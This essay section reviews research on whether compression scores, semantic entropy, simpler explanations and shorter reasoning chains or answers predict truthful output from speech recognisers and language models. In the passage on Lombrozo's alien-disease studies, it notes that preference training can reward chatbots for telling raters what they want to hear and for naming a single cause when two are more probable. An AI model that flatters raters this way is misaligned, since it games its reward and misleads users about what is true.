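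Compression scores can fail to filter out confabulation in speech recognition. Whisper treats a segment as silent only if its no-speech probability is high and the average log-probability of the transcript is low. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, applied this rule to almost 27,000 clips without speech. The rule wrongly accepted 73% of the clips as speech with Whisper small and 87% with large-v3. The invented transcripts often had high average probabilities, which fits the idea that the decoder produces familiar phrases when there is nothing to transcribe.

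A separate language model does not help much either. Jasiński and colleagues scored the earnings-call transcripts by their probability under GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random invented transcript scores as more suspicious than a random accurate one, so 50% is no better than guessing. GPT-2's score reached 66.0%, while a count of repeated five-word sequences reached 50.3%. A classifier based on Whisper's internal activations reached 85% to 88%, but it needed human-labelled transcripts for training.

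Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues introduced, measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. A program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates the average number of bits needed to say which group an answer belongs to. If the answers divide evenly among three wordings of "Paris", recording the wording takes 1.58 bits but recording the meaning takes none. If ten answers name ten different birthdays, recording the meaning takes 3.3 bits. A score based on the probability of the wording would make the model look uncertain in both cases.

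In the 2024 paper, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUC of 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for the same calculation without grouping answers by meaning. This is good evidence that the grouping helps, though the models are now old. The filter needs several answers to each question, so it takes more compute than reading off one probability.

Low semantic entropy means only that the model keeps giving the same answer. It does not help detect a misconception the model has learned well, or a false claim that the model scores as highly as a fact. Guo and Li's theorem concerns such false claims, and shows that every threshold trades confabulation against refusal. Chlon and colleagues similarly note that a vote among several answers may still be confidently wrong when the evidence is insufficient.

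Changing the input may expose some errors that repeated sampling misses. When Barański and colleagues shortened or lengthened clips without speech, Whisper often still invented text, but only 18% to 31% of the inventions matched its transcript of the original clip. As with reordering the passages, the change should not have affected the correct output, which was still an empty transcript. The researchers did not test whether comparing transcripts this way could work as a filter, however, and cutting a clip that contains speech would also change the correct transcript.

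### Filtering the training data

Developers can also score documents by gzip ratio before training. This identifies extremes well, since pages that repeat an advertisement hundreds of times compress to almost nothing and strings of random characters hardly compress. Most ordinary prose, true or false, falls between these extremes. Changing a bridge's opening year from 1937 to 1950 throughout an archive would leave the compressed file about the same size.

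Filtering out the least compressible text could even remove useful facts. A telephone directory, for example, compresses poorly because its numbers follow no pattern. Without the directory, a model would have to guess the numbers.

Some developers instead measure a document's code length under a language model trained on text they trust. This filter favours text that resembles the trusted text. Random errors tend to lengthen the code, but so do true statements that few people have made. A model trained on medical writing from before the 1980s would probably have assigned a long code to the first papers that attributed stomach ulcers to bacteria.

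Popular errors get shorter codes. If 60% of texts about a broken mirror repeat the myth, as in the earlier example, a model that matches those frequencies encodes the myth in 0.74 bits and the truth in 1.32 bits. A filter that kept only statements below 1 bit would keep every copy of the myth and delete every correction. When the false and true versions are equally common and predictable, as with the consistent false rules in Krestnikov's experiments, the score cannot distinguish them.

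Whisper's training data probably contained a falsehood of this kind. Aparin and colleagues explain that OpenAI collected the recordings from the internet without checking them by hand, so silence or music may have been paired with unrelated text. Barański and colleagues point to video subtitles as the source of phrases such as "thanks for watching". These captions are normal sentences with low gzip ratios, and only their pairing with silence is wrong. If many videos have the same pairing, the pairing also becomes easy to predict.

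Even a filter that finds such errors may not teach a model to avoid them. Zolkepli discusses systems trained on Whisper's transcripts after developers have removed those that look wrong. The new model then sees almost no examples of noise where the correct output is no text. Zolkepli argues that it can therefore inherit the tendency to invent text, but the paper does not test this by comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered transcripts.

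Zolkepli instead trained Whisper large-v3 on noise labelled with an empty transcript. In one configuration, this reduced the share of voice-free recordings with invented words from 99.9% to 15.0%. But the model also became worse at transcribing commonly invented phrases when a synthetic voice spoke them, recovering 51.1% instead of 69.8%. Adding 22,845 recordings of such phrases to the training data raised recovery to 82.7%, and the model invented words on 47.8% of the voice-free recordings. Across all 33 configurations, adding the spoken phrases improved recovery in 32 and reduced invention in 31. Whisper had to learn from the same words both as inventions over noise and as correct transcripts of speech, and their compressed length is the same in both cases.

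## Do shorter explanations and shorter reasoning give truer answers?

Chatbot users can't see how many bits an answer takes to encode, so they judge its simplicity by what they can see, such as the number of causes it names, the number of steps in its argument, or its length. An answer that takes few bits to encode may still be many words long.

### One common cause or two separate ones

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) studied which explanations people prefer, using an invented planet of 750 aliens. One alien has sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Nothing else causes either symptom, so the alien must have Tritchet's syndrome or both of the other diseases.

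Suppose each disease affects 50 aliens, or one in 15, and having one doesn't change the chance of having another. The probability of Tritchet's syndrome is 1/15, and the probability of the other two together is 1/15 × 1/15, or 1/225. Either explanation would make the symptoms certain, so the single disease is 15 times as probable. Each further independent assumption multiplies an explanation's probability by a number below one. In bits, one disease takes 3.9 and two take 7.8.

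Counting causes gives the same ranking as counting bits here only because the diseases are equally common. Suppose that 610 aliens have Morad's disease and 620 have a Humel infection, while Tritchet's syndrome still affects 50. We would expect about 504 aliens to have both of the common diseases, so the explanation with two causes is ten times as probable as the one with a single cause, and it takes only 0.6 bits. A single cause is less probable than two separate causes whenever its probability is lower than the product of theirs.

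Multiplying the probabilities also understates how likely the two-cause explanation is if the diseases tend to occur together. If each disease affects 50 aliens but half of those with Morad's disease also have a Humel infection, 25 aliens have both. The single disease is then only twice as probable as the pair, rather than 15 times.

### What people prefer

When Lombrozo gave no information about how common the diseases were, 96% of students chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. That is a reasonable choice if one assumes that the diseases are about equally common. In a second experiment, Lombrozo told each group of 18 students how many aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50 aliens, but the other two became more common from group to group:

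| Expected number of aliens with both other diseases | Students who chose the single disease |
|---|---|
| 3 | 94% |
| 56 | 89% |
| 73 | 61% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 504 | 39% |

The students took the frequencies into account, but as a group they behaved as if the single disease started out about four times as likely as the pair. More than a third still chose it when the odds were ten to one against it. Most of them could have worked out the odds, since 69% correctly solved a separate maths problem requiring the same kind of calculation.

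In another version, students saw the aliens' test results on a screen instead of reading totals. Some chose the single disease even though the pair of diseases was twice as probable. These students later estimated, on average, that 19% of aliens had the single disease, compared with 8% among students who chose the pair. The true figure was 6.7%. The simple explanation seems to have distorted the first group's memory of the evidence.

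The preference mostly disappeared when Lombrozo stated how many aliens had both diseases. With 73 such aliens, only 17% of students chose the single disease. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a weaker effect, and 46% still chose the single disease.

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters share these students' preference, a chatbot can earn higher ratings by naming one cause even when two causes are twice as probable. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes more generally how training on human preferences can reward what people want to hear over what is true. Lombrozo's students judged invented diseases, so we can't infer from their results how strongly the preference affects a trained chatbot. The results do suggest that raters would judge better if they saw the probability of each complete explanation.

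People also don't always prefer fewer causes. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a later study of 544 adults, found that this preference was strongest when one or two causes explained two independent effects. It was modest when they explained a single effect, and it reversed under another arrangement of causes.

### Can models find the simplest explanation?

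*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tested whether language models could find simple explanations in invented worlds. A program builds a hierarchy of concepts with made-up names, gives them members and properties, and hides some of the facts. The model receives the remaining facts and some observations, and has to supply hypotheses that explain the observations. For example, it might read that Amy, Pamela and Jerry are "dalpists" and that all three are rainy. The simplest hypothesis is that all dalpists are rainy.

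A model could also explain these observations by repeating them as three separate hypotheses, much as one could write out the list of birds without using a rule. Sun and Saparov therefore used two measures of accuracy. An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it exactly matches the hidden facts. They also score the quality of a valid answer by how often it uses each hypothesis:

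quality = average uses per hypothesis in the model's answer / average uses per hypothesis in the simplest answer.

In one example, three hypotheses explain everything, and each is used three times. If a model replaces "all rodents are mammals" with separate claims about rats and squirrels, and adds an unnecessary claim that all cats are hairy, it has five hypotheses with ten uses in total. Each is then used twice on average instead of three times, so the model's quality score is 2/3.

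With one hidden fact and a one-level tree, every model was right more than 80% of the time by both measures. With several hidden facts, most models fell from above 80% to below 50% as the tree grew from one level to two, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. With four levels, all the models explained the observations at least 20% of the time but rarely found the simplest explanation. GPT-5.4 and o3, two OpenAI reasoning models, did better than the older Llama 3 70B, but they still explained the observations (weak accuracy) clearly more often than they found the simplest explanation (strong accuracy). Common mistakes included reversing a relationship ("all mammals are cats"), adding unnecessary hypotheses and inventing concepts.

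The benchmark doesn't test whether simple explanations tend to be true, because the program generates the observations from the simplest explanation. Having fewer hypotheses also doesn't always make an explanation more probable. "All rodents are mammals" is a single hypothesis, but it implies that rats and squirrels are mammals, so it can't be more probable than those two claims together. Sun and Saparov justify their score by assuming that theories with fewer basic facts are more probable.

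Simplicity in this sense also differs from brevity. Three people chose the best and most concise of three candidate explanations for each of 100 problems. The quality score matched the majority choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on length and an expected 33% for random choice.

### Scoring competing explanations

If wrong answers are harder to defend, their explanations should need more steps and assumptions. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, tested this idea with questions about causes and effects. A question might ask which of two possible causes killed a plant. They had GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models write an explanation arguing for each answer, then used features of those explanations to guess which answer was right.

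They measured parsimony by proof depth and concept drift. Proof depth is the number of rules a logic program needs to get from the premise to the conclusion. Concept drift is the number of nouns in the explanation that don't appear in the question or the answer. The table shows their results averaged over the three models and two sets of questions. Guessing would score 50%.

| Feature | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with all features so far |
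|---|---|---|
| Consistency: the logic program can prove the conclusion | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Parsimony: proof depth | 59.8% | 60.2% |
| Parsimony: concept drift | 61.3% | 67.2% |
| Coherence: each "if" supports its "then" | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Uncertainty: hedging words such as "probably" | 61.8% | 73.0% |

The two measures of parsimony added about 14 points, more than the other features. These gains depend on the order in which the features were added, because a later feature can add only what the earlier ones missed. Hedging was the best single predictor but added just 2.5 points at the end. Consistency was almost useless because the models could construct a valid argument for either answer. On average, their arguments for wrong answers had 6% more steps and 10% more new concepts.

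This resembles the false opening date of the bridge, which required extra assumptions to explain away the archive. But the experiment measured how hard it was for the models to defend an answer, and a model that had learned a popular misconception could presumably defend it in very few steps. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't check facts and that a false explanation can be logically consistent. People chose the right answer about 93% of the time, so even the combined score was a fairly weak guide.

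### When more steps helped

Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, found that longer chains helped the models of that time. They put eight worked examples in the prompt before each school maths problem from GSM8K. When they replaced the usual examples, which averaged 3.4 steps, with examples averaging 9 steps, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 55.4%.

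The number of steps in each example mattered more than the length of the prompt. A prompt with eight nine-step examples scored 58.5% on a smaller set of problems, while one with 24 three-step examples scored 51%, although both had 72 steps in total. A prompt with 50% more text but fewer steps did slightly worse than the one with nine-step examples.

Fu and colleagues also sampled 50 solutions to each problem and took a vote on the answer. Counting only the 30 or 40 solutions with the most steps usually worked best, while counting only those with the fewest steps was always worse than counting all of them. They attributed this to short solutions often relying on shortcuts. The gain from this kind of voting was small, at 1.1 points for GPT-3 on the full test.

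### When the shortest chain is best

Developers have since trained reasoning models to produce chains of thousands of tokens, in which the model tries several approaches and checks its work. For these models, the relationship between length and accuracy looks different. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, had four open models answer each question 20 times. They then compared the answers from the shortest chain, a random one and the longest. On 90 problems from mathematics competitions, accuracy was:

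| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

On difficult science questions, the shortest chain scored 1.0 to 4.0 points higher than a random one for three of the models and 0.4 points lower for R1-670B. The longest chain did clearly worse for all four. Avoiding very long chains therefore seems safer than always choosing the shortest.

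Hassid and colleagues compared answers to the same question because hard questions produce both long chains of reasoning and wrong answers. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 90% right, and writes 10,000 on each hard question and gets 30% right. With equal numbers of both, its correct answers average 4,000 tokens and its wrong ones 9,000, even though length makes no difference to accuracy on any given question.

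Many comparisons of longer and shorter answers don't control for question difficulty. *MolecularIQ* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, reports that failed answers were much longer than successful ones and suggests that the extra reasoning was unproductive, but harder questions could produce the same pattern. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) found that wrong answers on reasoning tasks had longer reasoning chains and attributed the extra length to the difficulty of the problems. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested reasoning about other people's beliefs, errors clustered among the longest responses, most clearly on the most complex benchmark.

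Studies that compare many answers to the same question still find that length matters, but not all of them find that the shortest answers are the most accurate. *To Think or Not to Think: Allocating Reasoning Where It Helps* (2026) compared the length of each reasoning chain with the average length of correct chains for the same question. On questions that a model sometimes got right, accuracy was highest at or slightly below that average and fell for chains much shorter or much longer. On very easy and very hard questions, length made little difference to accuracy.

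Long chains may also result from errors rather than cause them. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 answers to each problem and again found that longer ones were less accurate. The researchers then cut wrong answers short and had the model continue them. For most of these answers, continuing from the first 20% of the text was significantly less likely to succeed than starting afresh. A model that makes an early mistake tends to write more while trying to recover. Cutting its chain short would save tokens but wouldn't correct the mistake, whereas starting again might.

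Training on shorter chains of reasoning gives some evidence that brevity itself can help. Hassid and colleagues generated ten solutions to each of 1,000 questions, then trained three copies of a 32-billion-weight model: one on the shortest solution to each question, one on the longest, and one on a solution picked at random. The copy trained on short solutions scored 57.9% on the competition problems, against 56.0% for long solutions and 56.3% for random ones. With only 90 problems, that difference is too small to establish that brevity helps.

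### Asking for a short answer

Users can ask a model to be brief, but the effect on accuracy depends on the question. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions based partly on satire and other false stories. One example was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. Instructions such as "Answer the question briefly" made 11 of the models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20%.

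Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave too little room to explain why a claim is false. A model could still reject the false premise in five words ("None, that story is satire"), but naming a country answers the question more directly.

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) reports that limiting large models to 50 words on maths problems and 10 on reading questions raised their accuracy by 26.3 percentage points. However, Hakim measured this only on 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones. If we select problems that a model got wrong with one prompt, almost any change of prompt is likely to improve its score. Hakim didn't test a neutral rewording of the prompt, which would have shown how much of the gain came from brevity.

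The results also varied by task. On maths and science problems, the large models overtook the small ones when they had to be brief. On BoolQ, which requires combining information from several sentences of a passage, the large models' disadvantage grew slightly.

Short answers can also look more accurate because they make fewer claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with two claims is free of errors 90% of the time and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time, even though the individual claims are equally reliable. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found a similar problem when an automatic judge scored how well documents supported a model's answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, concise answers scored 0.179 higher than verbose ones, but 0.110 lower after adjustment for length.

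Comparisons between different models are even weaker evidence about the effect of brevity. In *HalluScore* (2026), a test with Arabic questions, OpenAI's o3 averaged about five words per answer and gave false answers more than 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet averaged about 22 words and gave false answers 36% of the time. However, models with longer answers more often mixed true and false statements. The models also differ in much besides answer length, including how well they handle Arabic.
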